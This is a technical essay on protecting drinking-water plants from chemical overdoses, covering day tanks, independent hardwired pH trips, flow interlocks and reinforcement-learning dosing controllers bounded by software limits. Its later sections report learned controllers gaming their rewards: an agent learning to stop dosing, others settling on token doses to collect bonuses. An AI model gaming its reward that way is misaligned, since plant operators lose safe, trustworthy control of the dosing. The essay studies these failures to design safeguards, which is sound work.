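Ludwigson lists preventing overfeeds among the benefits of a day tank, but adds that designers often leave it out and rely on modern controls and instruments instead. That is reasonable if the danger is a sticking valve or a tired operator. However, an intruder with access to the PLC may be able to change those controls, but not the amount of chemical in a tank.

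The standards disagree on whether a plant needs a day tank at all.

| Standard | Is a day tank required? | Size | Automatic refilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten States (2012), from the Minnesota Department of Health | Yes, with bulk storage | Should hold no more than 30 hours' supply | Only if the state authorizes it |
| Montana DEQ | Yes, with bulk tanks over 55 gallons | Should hold no more than 30 hours' supply | Prohibited |
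| Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment | No | 20 to 30 hours' supply at peak flow | Prohibited |

Colorado's figure allows a bigger tank than it seems to, because a tank sized for 30 hours at peak flow holds 60 hours' supply if the plant normally runs at half that flow.

The 55-gallon threshold also allows enough chemical on line to overdose a small plant. The Ten States Standards let a state allow feeding straight from a shipping container of that size, presumably because a drum seems small. A drum of 50 percent caustic contains about 159 kg of sodium hydroxide, which is 11 days' supply for a plant one-fiftieth the size of the example plant. Emptying the drum into that plant's 100 m³ clearwell would give a dose of about 1,690 mg/L and a pH of about 12.6.

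### Why a person should do the refilling

With automatic refilling, a level switch in the day tank starts a transfer pump whenever the level drops. If the dosing pump empties the tank faster, the transfer pump refills it sooner. The amount of chemical that can reach the water is therefore the whole bulk stock of 21,600 kg, rather than the 900 kg in the day tank.

The transfer pump can still be motor-driven, which all three standards allow if there is a level limit switch. The switch keeps the tank from overflowing but doesn't limit the total amount transferred, since the pump can start again as soon as the level falls. The engineer can wire the motor through a spring-loaded button beside the tank, so that the pump runs only while someone holds the button down. If the button only sends a signal to the PLC, someone with access to the PLC could start the transfer without pressing it.

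A bypass pipe from the bulk tank straight to the dosing pump can also defeat the limit if one valve on it is open. The standards require a way to keep the chemical flowing while a storage tank is out of service, and most of their storage-tank rules also apply to day tanks. A bypass is the obvious way to comply, but a second day tank is safer, as long as only one of the two can feed the pump at a time. If the plant must have the bypass, staff can remove a section of the pipe and store it until they need it.

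Whoever refills the tank also has to notice how much chemical has gone. After 24 hours at the normal dose, the example plant's tank should be down by about 940 L. An operator who finds it empty and refills it without finding out why makes another 900 kg available to the same fault or attack. All three standards require a scale or a level gauge on the tank. A line painted at the expected level would make an unusual drop obvious, even to someone whose control screen was showing false readings.

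### Handling and mix-ups

Daily refilling takes labor and exposes workers to caustic and acid, which can cause burns. A plant that nobody visits from Friday evening to Monday morning needs about 63 hours' supply, so a tank filled with 30 hours' supply on Friday would run dry late on Saturday night. The utility then has to pay for weekend visits, install a bigger tank or ask for automatic refilling. At the example plant, a 63-hour caustic tank could raise the caustic concentration in the full clearwell to about 480 mg/L, so the utility should cut the pump's capacity before it enlarges the tank.

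Every transfer also risks putting a chemical in the wrong tank. Mixing acid with hypochlorite releases chlorine gas, which can kill staff. Other mix-ups may go unnoticed until the chemical reaches the public. If a driver filled the example plant's empty caustic tank with 12 percent hypochlorite, the caustic pump would add about 16 mg/L of chlorine at its usual rate, four times the routine limit. At full speed it would add 32 mg/L, above the action level. Every setpoint would look normal, and the engineer sized the pump only for caustic.

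Standards mostly rely on labels to keep chemicals out of the wrong tank. The Ten States Standards and Montana DEQ require clear labels at the offloading area and on the day tank's filling point. Colorado also asks for "locking mechanisms or other standard protocols", so a written procedure would be enough. The Ten States Standards are stricter for aqua ammonia, requiring either a lockout or a connector that doesn't fit the hoses used for other chemicals. A plant could use a different connector for each chemical, on both bulk and day tanks, so that a driver who misread the label could not attach the hose.

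## Independent analyzers and hardwired shutoff

Even with its day tank, the example plant could send out dangerously caustic water at night, because the tank takes nearly 15 hours to run dry. To end an overdose sooner, the plant needs an analyzer on the treated water and a circuit that cuts off the chemical when the reading goes too high. Engineers call this automatic shutoff a trip.

Many plants already have a pH or chlorine analyzer that can stop a pump. This protects against tampering only if an intruder who controls the PLC cannot also control the shutoff. WaterISAC's *12 Cybersecurity Fundamentals for Water and Wastewater Utilities* (2024) devotes its eighth chapter to this problem.

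### What independence requires

Engineers using layers of protection analysis credit a second safeguard only if it is independent of the first. Wright and colleagues reviewed this method and five others, and found that all six rely on the assumption that nobody can alter the safety controls. Engineers may therefore count a safeguard as reliable even if an intruder can switch it off.

An independent trip on a caustic feed needs:

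- **A separate probe.** If the dose controller uses the same probe and fouling makes it read low, the controller adds more caustic while the low reading keeps the trip from acting.
- **A separate sample line.** One blocked tube could otherwise give both probes the same stale water.
- **A separate power supply.** WaterISAC warns that a transfer switch connected to the network can become a single point of failure for both utility and emergency power, and that networked battery backups need the same care. The relay should need power to keep the pump running, so that a power failure or a cut wire stops the feed.
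- **A trip setting that nobody can change over the network.** Someone has to stand at the instrument to change it.
- **A relay that cuts the pump's power without the PLC.** A stop command sent to the pump's drive over the network does not count.

The probe can still send its reading to the PLC, as long as the connection cannot carry anything back to the probe. A plain 4–20 milliamp signal, which represents the reading as an electric current, meets this condition, but many instruments also send and receive digital messages over the same wires.

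A trip built like this keeps working while staff are locked out of their controllers, as they were in Minnesota in July 2026. In SC Media's *Unspecified threat actors targeting US water systems, CISA warns*, Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos estimated that finding every exposed device and rebuilding remote access can take days or weeks, but a utility may have only hours.

### WaterISAC's eighth fundamental

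WaterISAC's chapter "Install Independent Cyber-Physical Safety Systems" points out that few utilities have cybersecurity experts, but all have staff or consultants who know how their process can go wrong. It asks these people to imagine an attacker with full knowledge and total control of the plant's computers, work out how that person could injure someone or break equipment, and add a physical safeguard for each case. Slow gearing on a valve, for example, prevents the pressure surge that could burst a pipe. For overdosing, WaterISAC suggests careful pump sizing, a hardwired shutoff, or both.

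The chapter illustrates the shutoff with sodium hydroxide. The pH analyzer has a "hi-hi" contact, a switch that trips at a higher pH than the ordinary high alarm. The contact is wired to the metering pump through a relay panel and stops the pump when it trips. The trip also raises one alarm through the main control system and another directly in the control room, so operators would still get the second alarm if an intruder suppressed the first.

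WaterISAC cites a 2017 attack on a Saudi petrochemical plant, known as Triton or Trisis, in which attackers compromised a safety system connected to the control system. WaterISAC warns against putting control logic and safety logic in the same PLC. Two separate devices offer no more protection than one if the same network access reaches both.

This warning applies to WaterISAC's own example. The hi-hi level is a setting inside the analyzer, so the relay and wiring provide no protection if someone can change that setting remotely.

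MassDEP, by contrast, accepts hardwired interlocks but recommends considering PLCs for the safety controls of all but the simplest systems because they are more flexible. This text dates from December 2009, and MassDEP's *Guidelines for Public Water Systems* still lists it as the current chapter. The flexibility that lets an engineer adjust a trip also helps an intruder, so WaterISAC's position is sounder for any chemical that can injure people.

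WaterISAC also cautions that a safety system must not make the water service less reliable. As a conservative first step, it suggests independent alarms, such as a separate logger with its own link to the control center. Staff would investigate if the logger's reading differed from the main system's.

An alarm cannot trip the plant by mistake, but the response to it can be slow. DWQR's *Incident Assessment Roberton WTW July 2010* (2010), from Scotland's drinking water regulator, describes an on-call operator who dismissed one alarm as false because the plant had shut down earlier. A second alarm, for cloudy water, reached him at 9:17 p.m. Remote readings looked normal at first, and he did not arrive until 11:00. He found two coagulant pumps overdosing the water, one in manual mode and the other in automatic. The example plant would treat about 515 m³ of water in the hour and 43 minutes between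 the second alarm and his arrival.

### What to measure

For caustic (sodium hydroxide), pH is the obvious thing to measure because it tracks how harmful the water is. For hypochlorite, it is the chlorine residual, the chlorine left in the water after dosing. MassDEP requires an analyzer for each critical chemical but accepts a stand-in measurement, such as pH for caustic.

The analyzer has to work at overdose levels as well as normal ones. Some chlorine analyzers add a dye that turns pink, but a very high chlorine level can bleach the dye, producing a reading near zero. Others respond mainly to the form of chlorine that dominates at low pH, so a caustic overfeed makes them read low. Before buying an analyzer, a utility should ask what it reads at MassDEP's action level of 25 mg/L and well above it.

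Conductivity, a measure of how well water carries electric current, is a good second check on caustic. If the example plant's water contained few other salts, raising the dose from normal to the level that reaches pH 11 would roughly triple its conductivity. The sensor has no fragile glass bulb, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way as a pH probe. But salt also raises conductivity, so the sensor is a poor choice for brackish water like Oldsmar's, and harmful levels of chlorine or fluoride would barely change the reading.

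### Where to sample

A probe beside the injection point may sit in a streak of almost pure caustic or miss the caustic. Further downstream the water is better mixed, but the reading comes later. The New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Design and Testing Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal* calls for a sampling point at least 75 feet downstream of injection, with a pipe that brings the sample back to the injection station.

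The trip's probe should be upstream of the clearwell. If the example plant's 80 L/h pump ran at full speed all night, a probe downstream of a full, perfectly mixed clearwell would not read pH 10 for nearly five hours. The trip could then stop the feed, but 5,000 m³ of water would already be at that pH.

MassDEP's rule covers the water that pumps discharge into the distribution system, so the analyzer would usually be downstream of the tank. A probe there is still useful because it measures what customers are about to receive, including any chemical that entered the tank by another route.

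### The trip level

The trip level must be above the plant's normal variation and far enough below the harmful level to allow for probe error. The margin is easier to judge in terms of dose.

| Trip level (pH) | Dose that reaches it at the example plant (mg/L) |
|---|---|
| 9.0 | 107 |
| 9.5 | 119 |
| 10.0 | 149 |
| 10.5 | 196 |
| 11.0 | 255 |

The plant normally doses 100 mg/L, so a trip at pH 9 would shut it down whenever the pump ran 7 percent high. A trip at pH 11 would leave no margin for error. A good choice is an alarm at 9.5 and a trip at 10. Even if the probe read 0.3 too low, the trip would act at a true pH of 10.3, which corresponds to a dose of about 176 mg/L.

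A low trip or alarm may also be useful, since a failed caustic feed brings the water to pH 6.0. MassDEP asks for high and low alarms on critical feeds.

### The delay

An overdose continues until the dosed water reaches the probe, the probe responds, and the relay opens. Suppose the example plant's main is 300 mm across and follows the 75-foot rule. The sample returns through tubing with a 10 mm bore, at one liter a minute.

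| Step | At 300 m³/h | At 75 m³/h |
|---|---|---|
| Water reaches the sampling point | 19 s | 78 s |
| Sample returns to the analyzer | 108 s | 108 s |
| Probe responds (assumed) | 30 s | 30 s |
| Timer confirms the reading (assumed) | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | about 3 min | about 4 min |

The narrow sample line causes more delay than the main does. If a partial blockage cut its flow to a quarter of a liter a minute, the return trip alone would take more than seven minutes. With a clean line, five minutes is a reasonable allowance for the whole sequence.

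At full flow, 25 m³ of water passes in five minutes. If the plant could dose 11,100 mg/L, that water would add about 55 mg/L to a full clearwell once mixed, and the pH would settle near 10.1. Before mixing, the water would be at pH 13.4 and could badly burn anyone who drank it. It would have to mix with about 1,750 m³ of normally dosed water, over a third of the clearwell, to fall below pH 11.

| Feed before the trip acts | Water dosed in 5 min (m³) | pH of the slug | Normal water needed to bring it below pH 11 (m³) | Added to the full clearwell (mg/L) |
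|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,100 mg/L at 300 m³/h | 25 | 13.4 | 1,750 | 55 |
| 80 L/h pump at 300 m³/h | 25 | 10.6 | none | 0.5 |
| 80 L/h pump at 75 m³/h | 6 | 12.2 | 23 | 0.9 |

With the smaller pump, a five-minute delay is tolerable. Even at night, mixing the slug with only 23 m³ of ordinary water would bring it below pH 11, and that much mixing would probably happen soon after it entered the tank. A plant with an oversized pump would have to rely on a faster trip or on thorough mixing in the clearwell, and both are harder to guarantee.

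In Massachusetts, MassDEP's *Request for a Waiver from the Requirement for a Chemical Analyzer* (2016) calls for most applicants to provide calculations showing that the maximum dose entering the distribution system cannot exceed set limits. A small enough pump can therefore take the place of an analyzer. The 80 L/h caustic pump would probably not qualify, because it could exceed those limits when flow is low at night.

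The timer prevents a passing bubble from shutting down the plant, but it can also let a short slug through. At Oxford, Massachusetts, the probe failed to detect about eight gallons of potassium hydroxide. If the same volume of 50 percent caustic entered the example plant's main in one minute, it would raise 5 m³ of water to about pH 13, and a 60-second timer could let it all pass. Two trip settings work better than one, for example a 30-second delay at pH 10 and an immediate trip at pH 12.

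Draft language from NSF, a standards organization, for swimming-pool controllers includes a different kind of timer. It would disable the feed if a reading stays out of range too long or if a feed cycle runs longer than the manufacturer recommends. A water plant feeds chemical all day, so it could not copy the feed-cycle limit directly. It could instead limit how long a pump may run at full speed, which would work even if the probe failed.

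### One probe or several

A single probe can fail without anyone noticing, or give a false high reading and stop the plant. With two probes, the engineer can let either one trip the feed, which is safer but doubles the false trips. With three, the engineer can require any two to agree before the feed stops, which is called two-out-of-three voting.

To compare these, we assume that each probe fails unnoticed once every two years, that a quarterly test finds the fault, that each probe also reads falsely high for one day a year, and that the failures are independent.

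| Arrangement | Chance the trip fails when needed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One probe | 6% | 1 a year |
| Either of two | 0.5% | 2 a year |
| Two out of three | 1.3% | 1 in about 60 years |

These failure rates are invented to show the trade-off. Real probes sit in the same water, so slime or scale can coat them all. If one failure in ten affected every probe at once, the failure rate of each arrangement with several probes would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, more than doubling for either-of-two.

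Voting among three probes suits large plants, where a false shutdown is costly and technicians can maintain the probes. A small plant may do better with one pH probe and one conductivity sensor, either of which can stop the caustic feed, because an hour without caustic does little harm. More frequent tests would help as much as more equipment. Testing a single probe weekly instead of quarterly would cut the chance that it has failed unnoticed from 6 percent to about 0.5 percent.

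MWRA, the Boston-area supplier, has redundant pH analyzers that report to a continuously staffed control room.

### Resetting by hand

Once the shutoff trips, it should stay tripped until a person resets it. If it reset automatically, clean water would reach the probe after the feed stopped, the reading would fall, and the pump would start again with the same bad setpoint. A pump that ran for five minutes out of every ten would still deliver half the overdose. A latching relay, which stays open until someone presses a button on the panel, prevents this.

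MassDEP requires that a certified operator decide to restart and that the restart take place at the plant. An intruder with access to the HMI could use a reset button there, although the button would be more convenient for operators at night.

### What the trip should stop

Stopping the feed is not always safe, so the engineer has to choose a safe state, the condition the plant will be in after a trip.

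| Chemical | If only the feed stops | What the trip should stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fluoride | Little effect for days | The feed |
| Sodium hydroxide | Acidic water slowly corrodes pipes | The feed, and also the water if the slug is large or chemical may be leaking past the pump |
| Sodium hypochlorite | Microbes may survive | The feed and the water |

MassDEP requires both the water pumps and the metering pumps to stop when a reading is far enough out of range to harm the public. Stopping the water pumps also protects against an overdose that does not come from the metering pump. At Oxford, the chemical came through a faulty valve, which a relay on the metering pump would not have closed. A spring-closed valve on the chemical line, held open by the trip circuit, would also stop a siphon.

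Shutting off a town's water carries its own health risk because the mains lose pressure. A trip that stops only the flow into the clearwell avoids much of this problem, since the downstream pumps can keep supplying customers from storage. At the example plant, a full clearwell lasts nearly 17 hours. If the probe after the clearwell reads high, however, the stored water is already bad, and an operator must choose between distributing it and losing pressure.

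MassDEP exempts plants that are staffed around the clock from automatic shutdown. The exemption is reasonable for equipment faults, but during an attack the operator's screen may show a normal pH. At such a plant, the independent analyzer needs its own display and siren.

A trip also gives an intruder a new way to stop the plant, by raising the dose until it triggers the trip. The utility then loses some hours of treatment, which is much better than delivering the overdose. The pump cap reduces this risk if the highest dose it allows is below the trip level.

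### Stopping the feed when the water stops

A wired interlock, such as a contact on the water pump's motor starter, keeps the chemical pump from running when water isn't flowing. State fluoride rules often require something similar. Utah's rule, as published by Justia, allows the feed pump's electrical outlet to have power only while the well or service pump runs. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Supplemental Fluoridation* requires injection to stop when the water stops but doesn't specify the wiring.

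Past accidents may have influenced these rules. According to the Indian Health Service, a fluoride overfeed at Hooper Bay, Alaska, in May 1992 made an estimated 296 people ill and killed one. Many tribally owned water systems then stopped adding fluoride.

A contact on the starter shows only that the motor has power. A closed valve or a broken coupling can stop the water while the motor keeps turning. MassDEP therefore also requires a flow meter or a thermal flow switch, which heats a small tip and senses how quickly passing water cools it. MassDEP prohibits pressure switches as the primary interlock because it considers them unreliable. Idaho Administrative Code *r. 58.01.08.536* allows them for fluoride, but only as a secondary control.

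The New Hampshire Administrative Code's *Safety Criteria for Chemical Additive(s) Proposal* (2014) requires at least two safeguards against overfeeding on any continuous feed. The options include a chemical pump wired to the water pump, a flow device that disconnects the chemical pump, and a continuous analyzer that does the same. Requiring two is a good idea, but a plant can satisfy the rule with the first two, and neither would stop overfeeding caused by a high setpoint while water is flowing, so an incident like the one at Oldsmar calls for the analyzer.

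Flow interlocks also give little protection when the flow is low but not zero. At the example plant, flows below 240 m³/h are dangerous, and if the flow switch acts only when the water stops, the pH trip is the only protection until then.

Technicians need to run the chemical pump for tests, and interlocks often get bypassed for this reason. MassDEP allows a hand setting only if a timer or a spring-loaded switch ends it within an hour. For plug-in pumps, it allows a second, timed outlet for testing. An hour is a long time for caustic, because the example plant's pump could bring 240 m³ of standing water to pH 11 in that time. A switch that stops the pump as soon as the technician lets go would be safer.

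### How probes and trips fail

Regulators have described individual probe failures, but good field data on how often pH probes fail in water plants are hard to find. A utility's own test log is therefore probably the best guide to how often it should clean and replace its probes.

| Failure | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Slime or scale on the probe | Slow response, often near the last value | Reading takes minutes to settle in a test solution |
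| Drift | Reading moves steadily away from the true pH | Disagreement with a hand-held meter |
| Cracked glass bulb | Reading stays near pH 7 | Same reading in every test solution |
| Blocked sample line | Analyzer keeps measuring old water | Unusually flat trend, little or no flow at the drain |
| Bypassed trip | Alarm sounds but the pump keeps running | Wire across the relay, switch left in manual |
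| Changed trip setting | Trip acts too late or never | Setting differs from the figure posted on the panel |

Several of these failures are easy to miss because they produce a steady, normal-looking reading. A small flow switch on the sample line can raise an alarm when the sample stops flowing. A second probe reveals many of the other failures because its reading differs from the first probe's.

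MassDEP requires quarterly tests of alarms and interlocks. Staff may trigger the alarm by changing its setting, either at the analyzer or through the plant's control software, or by putting the probe in a chemical standard (a solution of known strength). Only the last method tests the probe as well as the wiring. If staff can change the trip setting through the control software, the test also shows that the trip is not independent of that software.

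After the Oxford overfeed, MassDEP ordered the operating company to have its pH analyzers "calibrated to measure a minimum pH of 10", according to WaterWorld. That presumably means calibrating them up to at least pH 10. A probe calibrated only around neutral may be accurate in normal operation but misread the pH during an overdose. The order also required a log of all alarm tests and a third-party review of the critical feeds in two towns.

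Repeated false shutdowns may lead staff to bypass the shutoff, for example by fitting a wire across the relay until a new probe arrives. Separate alarm and trip levels reduce the temptation, as does keeping a spare probe on the shelf. If the plant must have a bypass, a key switch with a timer and a bright lamp is better than a loose wire.

Smart analyzers let staff read diagnostics and change settings, often including the trip level, from a phone or an office. Staff may not know about every connection. TechRadar reports that contractors often installed the cellular modems used by exposed water controllers, sometimes without proper documentation. An analyzer that came with a maintenance contract could have one too. The utility should look for a modem or antenna, disable wireless and remote configuration, and then try to change the trip setting from the control room. If that works, a separate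 trip module with its own dial, fed only by the probe's current signal, can perform the shutoff instead.

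## Learned dosing controllers and the limits in their software

Operators often find the right coagulant dose with a jar test. They add different amounts of coagulant to jars of raw water, see which jar comes out clearest, and set the pump to match. They also tend to add some extra in case the river turns muddy before the next test, according to *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022). A learned controller resets the dose every few minutes or even seconds based on sensor readings. This could make much of the extra coagulant unnecessary, but it also means the dose changes far too often for anyone to check each change.

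### How the program chooses a dose

The simplest learned controller is a formula fitted to a plant's records. Software finds the formula that best reproduces operators' past doses using past readings of turbidity (cloudiness), pH, flow and temperature. The controller then uses that formula to calculate a dose from current readings. It copies the operators' habits, including the extra chemical they add.

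Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples of good doses. The program, called an agent, tries actions, gets a numerical score called a reward after each one, and comes to favor the actions that lead to higher scores. Liu trained such an agent on a pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, which treats the same river water as the town's main plant but sends it to the drain. In the later version of the experiment, each cycle had five steps:

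1. The agent reads 12 of the plant's 473 values: turbidity and organic matter at three points each, three flow rates, the temperature, the coagulant pump's current rate and the plant's operating mode. The plant also measures pH, but the agent doesn't use it.
2. It scales the readings to between 0 and 1 and adds running averages, which serve as a short memory.
3. It estimates the long-run reward of raising the pump rate by 0.5 mL/min, lowering it by 0.5, or leaving it alone, and picks one. The rate has to stay between 0 and 10 mL/min.
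4. It sends the new rate to a server at the plant, which passes it to the PLC, and the PLC runs the pump.
5. It reads the sensors again, calculates the reward and adjusts its estimates.

The reward was

reward = − turbidity penalty − organic-matter penalty − 0.1 × pump rate

The turbidity penalty is zero while the filtered water stays below 0.1 NTU, the usual unit of cloudiness. At 0.1 NTU it jumps to 5, then grows by about 1.1 for every further 0.01 NTU. The organic-matter penalty is zero while the water transmits more than 90 percent of ultraviolet light. At 90 percent it jumps to 5, then grows by 0.5 for each percentage point below that.

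Running the pump at full speed incurs a penalty of only 1. If the agent estimates that more coagulant will prevent even a slight breach, the best-scoring choice is to use as much as it takes. The formula penalizes an overdose only for any cloudiness or organic matter it leaves behind. This did no harm at a pilot plant that emptied into a drain. But if a caustic controller were scored the same way, with a heavy penalty for acidic water and none for a high pH, only the price of the chemical would count against an overdose.

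The delay between a dose and its effect makes learning harder. Organic matter in the filtered water takes about 30 minutes to start responding to a new dose and about three hours to respond fully. The agent adds up the rewards that follow an action and gives less weight to later ones. Liu first used a weight that shrinks by 1 percent at each three-second step, so a reward 30 minutes away counts for about 0.2 percent of an immediate one. An agent that acted every three seconds showed no improvement in ten hours. With three minutes between actions, the reward rose, but Liu ran that test only once and cautions that luck or cleaner river water could explain the result.

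An earlier agent, trained in the winter of 2021, learned in all five runs to stop dosing. Ice and snow kept dirt out of the river, so the water met the turbidity limit without coagulant and a dose of zero earned the highest reward. The reward did not account for organic matter, which uses up chlorine, until Liu added it after talking to the plant's engineers and operators. The learning curves alone would not have revealed the omission, because the agent's score was perfect.

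### Advice, bounded setpoints and direct control

The risk depends on how much authority the plant gives the program.

| Arrangement | What the program produces | What changes the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A recommended dose | An operator, who enters it at the HMI |
| Setpoints within bounds | A new dose setpoint | The PLC, if the value is within the bounds |
| Direct control | A pump rate or speed | The pump, with the PLC only passing on the command |

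*Reinforcement learning-based DSS for coagulant and disinfectant dosage selection on drinking water* (Álvarez Díez, Pena Rois and colleagues, 2024) presents a decision support system (DSS), which recommends doses to a person. That person can reject an absurd dose, but after accepting a hundred sensible recommendations they may not look closely at the next.

When the program supplies only a dose setpoint, the PLC can still handle flow pacing. Liu's agent controlled the pump more directly by choosing its rate in mL/min. If the flow had halved while the pump was delivering 8 mL/min, the dose would have doubled, and an agent acting every three minutes would have needed 24 minutes to lower the rate to 4 mL/min.

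### What plants are using

RL Core Technologies, whose co-founder Martha White helped guide the Drayton Valley research, now sells this kind of control. The company's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* says the agent adjusts the coagulant setpoint at the town's drinking-water plant "within operator managed guardrails", meaning bounds that the operators set. It reports that chemical costs fell by 13 percent and that the plant's average response time fell from 12 hours to 1. It gives the second reduction as 95 percent, but the correct figure is about 92 percent.

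The baseline was operator dosing in 2025. RL Core doesn't say how long the comparison ran or whether the raw water was equally dirty under both methods, and it names no outside evaluator. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* repeats the 13 percent figure but describes it as a cut in chemical use, and also reports a 15 percent cut in the water used to clean filters. It gives no baseline or duration. The saving is plausible given how much extra chemical operators tend to add, but the figure comes from the vendor.

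It is also unclear when the work moved beyond the pilot plant. *ISL Adapt*, from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), says that all the pilot's water went to the sewer while the team experimented. Alberta Innovates, which funded the pilot, describes use in the main plant as a future hope. RL Core's later account is about the town's plant itself, although Alberta Municipalities still calls the project a pilot.

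A better test would run the agent on one set of filters and the old method on another, with both sets receiving the same river water. RL Core did something like this for a second agent, which controls filter cleaning. According to RL Core's *Drayton Valley Backwash Agent*, the membranes it controlled went from less permeable than the baseline set to more permeable over ten months. But a different agent was running on the baseline set until September, so the comparison was not with ordinary operation.

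RL Core's other dosing results come from odor scrubbers, which use chemicals to clean foul air at wastewater sites. The company's *How Smart Process Automation Cut Wastewater Chemical Costs By $75,000 Annually* reports a saving of about 25 percent at one facility, where the software adjusts setpoints for pH, water flow and oxidation-reduction potential, a measure of how strongly the solution oxidizes. RL Core claims on its home page that EPCOR, a Canadian utility, used 47 percent less scrubber chemical. The two figures may come from different sites or measure different things.

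None of these figures measures how well the guardrails work. To judge that, an engineer would want to know how often the agent reached a bound, how often operators took over, and what the water conditions were each time.

In 2026, RL Core launched a general product called RLTune. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* says that RLTune sits on top of a plant's existing controls, starts by learning from a year or two of past data, and keeps learning as it runs. Chief executive Ganesh Rao told the magazine that operators keep the final say because he thinks people aren't ready to let such software run a plant alone. Operators also know things the software doesn't, such as that a football game will change demand that evening.

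In the same article, White argued for automation on the grounds that people have other work to do and can't sit at a terminal changing a dosing rate every five minutes. But for the same reason, they can't review a change every five minutes, or 288 a day. She also said the software doesn't learn directly from what operators do when they take over. If an operator corrects a dose and hands back control, the same dose may return.

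The Water Research Foundation's project 5385, which concerns wastewater rather than drinking water, takes a more cautious approach. According to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection* (2026), engineers will use machine learning to control the hypochlorite and ammonia that disinfect treated wastewater at a reclamation plant in Los Angeles County. The program will first run in shadow mode, in which the doses it chooses are not applied, and will then control dosing under operators' supervision. The study will last 24 months and has no results yet.

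California requires disinfectant concentration multiplied by contact time to be at least 450 mg-min/L, for example 5 mg/L for 90 minutes. The plant has usually stayed well above this, and the project aims to save about $80,000 a year by running closer to it. The project's main danger is therefore too little disinfectant, so a minimum on the setpoint matters more than a maximum.

### What records and simulations show

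Other researchers have worked from stored records or in simulation, where a bad choice cannot harm anyone.

In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) predicted sensor readings at a drinking-water plant. It was probably the Drayton Valley pilot, which also tests its filter membranes at 4:30 every morning. The plant reports 480 values a second, of which 185 vary. In the main experiment, a neural network trained on four days of data and then predicted readings on the fifth, including the pressure on the filter roughly 100 seconds ahead. The researchers replayed the fifth day from records, so the network did not control any equipment.

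In a harder test, they trained on most of November and predicted the first week of December, comparing a frozen network with one that kept learning as new data came in. Both were far off at first, and only the second became accurate. This is a good reason to let a controller keep learning while in use, but it makes the controller harder to approve. The controller a utility tests in November will have changed by December, and freezing it would leave it fitted to November's conditions. Any limit on the dose therefore has to be enforced outside the part that learns.

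The AI for Drinking Water Chlorination Challenge, held at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, used a simulated pipe network. Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), who used the same setup in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, say that successful entries ranged from fixed rules to deep reinforcement learning. In this setup, a controller reads 17 chlorine sensors and two flow meters and sets the chlorine injection at five stations every five minutes for three days. Contamination enters at times and places the controller cannot sense directly.

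They started with random neural networks and bred the better ones over 100 generations, using a fast imitation of the simulator to score them. They then ran the chosen controllers in the full simulator on one three-day scenario kept out of training. The table compares one of these controllers with two simple policies and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Lower is better in every column.

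| Policy | Infection risk | Chlorine outside its bounds | Chlorine used |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.16 | 0.11 | 3,637 |
| Constant 250 mg/L | 3.61 | 0.84 | 1,080,000 |
| Best evolved controller | 3.63 | 0.46 | 484,300 |
| Random, 0 to 10,000 mg/L | 0.11 | 16.67 | 21,650,000 |

The policy trained with PPO ended up injecting almost no chlorine. The evolved controller matched the constant policy's infection risk with less than half the chlorine, a useful result, but one scenario is weak evidence. Random injections of up to 10,000 mg/L had by far the lowest infection risk because they added so much chlorine to the network. The setup allowed such injections, and only the other objectives discouraged them. Controllers built this way need a much lower injection limit before they control a real pump.

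*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Dosing Optimization in a Municipal Wastewater Treatment* (2026) has the weakest simulation. The researchers used 227 records, about one a day, from a plant in northern China to build a neural network that predicts six measures of the outgoing water from 15 readings and the doses of two chemicals, an iron salt and a polymer. On average, the network explained about 34 percent of the variation in those measures. The researchers then used it as a virtual plant to train and test three controllers, which scored 69 to 70 points. A conventional rule that doses in proportion to the incoming load scored 61, and random dosing scored 46.

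The two best controllers settled on very small doses, possibly because of how the reward was designed. It gives 10 points for using any iron salt when phosphorus in the outgoing water is low, and another 10 for using any polymer when suspended solids are low. The researchers added these bonuses partly to discourage near-zero dosing, but a token dose earns the same bonuses as a large one. The controllers' average doses lowered the reward by 1.66 points, while the bonuses could add up to 20.

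When the researchers raised the incoming pollution by half, one controller cut its chemical cost to 1.38, and the virtual plant still met every limit in 84 percent of cases, compared with 78 percent for the conventional rule. The researchers present this as evidence of safety, but it could equally mean that the virtual plant underestimates the harm of dosing too little because it was trained on few days with such high pollution. They acknowledge that the controller may rate low doses too favorably. A real plant should not run this controller without a minimum dose.

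### Four kinds of software limit

A software limit changes or rejects the controller's output before it reaches the pump. A penalty in the reward only subtracts points, so a controller can still incur it if it gains more reward elsewhere. This includes the penalties that the wastewater study calls hard constraints.

| Limit | What it does | Where plants usually keep it | Who can usually edit it |
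|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Keeps the setpoint between a minimum and a maximum | Optimizer, HMI or PLC | Vendor, operators or controls engineer |
| Rate of change | Caps how fast the setpoint can move | Optimizer or PLC | Vendor or controls engineer |
| Fallback | Switches to a default dose when data or the connection fails | PLC | Controls engineer, though operators may set the default dose |
| Operator override | Returns the dose to manual control | A button on the HMI and a mode setting in the PLC | Anyone with an operator login |

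The optimizer here is the computer that runs the learned controller, which may be at the plant or at the vendor's office.

#### Range

Suppose the example plant lets a learned controller choose its caustic setpoint, within software limits of 60 and 140 mg/L. In the plant's usual water, 60 mg/L gives a pH of about 6.7 and 140 mg/L about 9.9, so neither would hurt anyone. The limits would block a setpoint with a misplaced decimal point, or an extreme one chosen on a day unlike any in the training data. The minimum would also stop the controller from learning to save money by not dosing.

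However, the range check applies to the setpoint, and the true dose can differ. If the flow meter reads twice the true flow, a setpoint of 140 mg/L passes the check, but the PLC delivers 280 mg/L and the pH reaches about 11.2.

Someone also has to be able to move the bounds. If the raw water turned acidic and needed 150 mg/L, a maximum of 140 would be too low. This is a good reason to let operators change the bounds, but anyone who stole an operator's password could then change them too. Two levels of bounds would limit the damage. Operators could move their bounds between 50 and 160 mg/L, and only a controls engineer could change those outer limits in the PLC. Even in the mildest water considered earlier, the harmful dose is 164 mg/L, just above the outer maximum.

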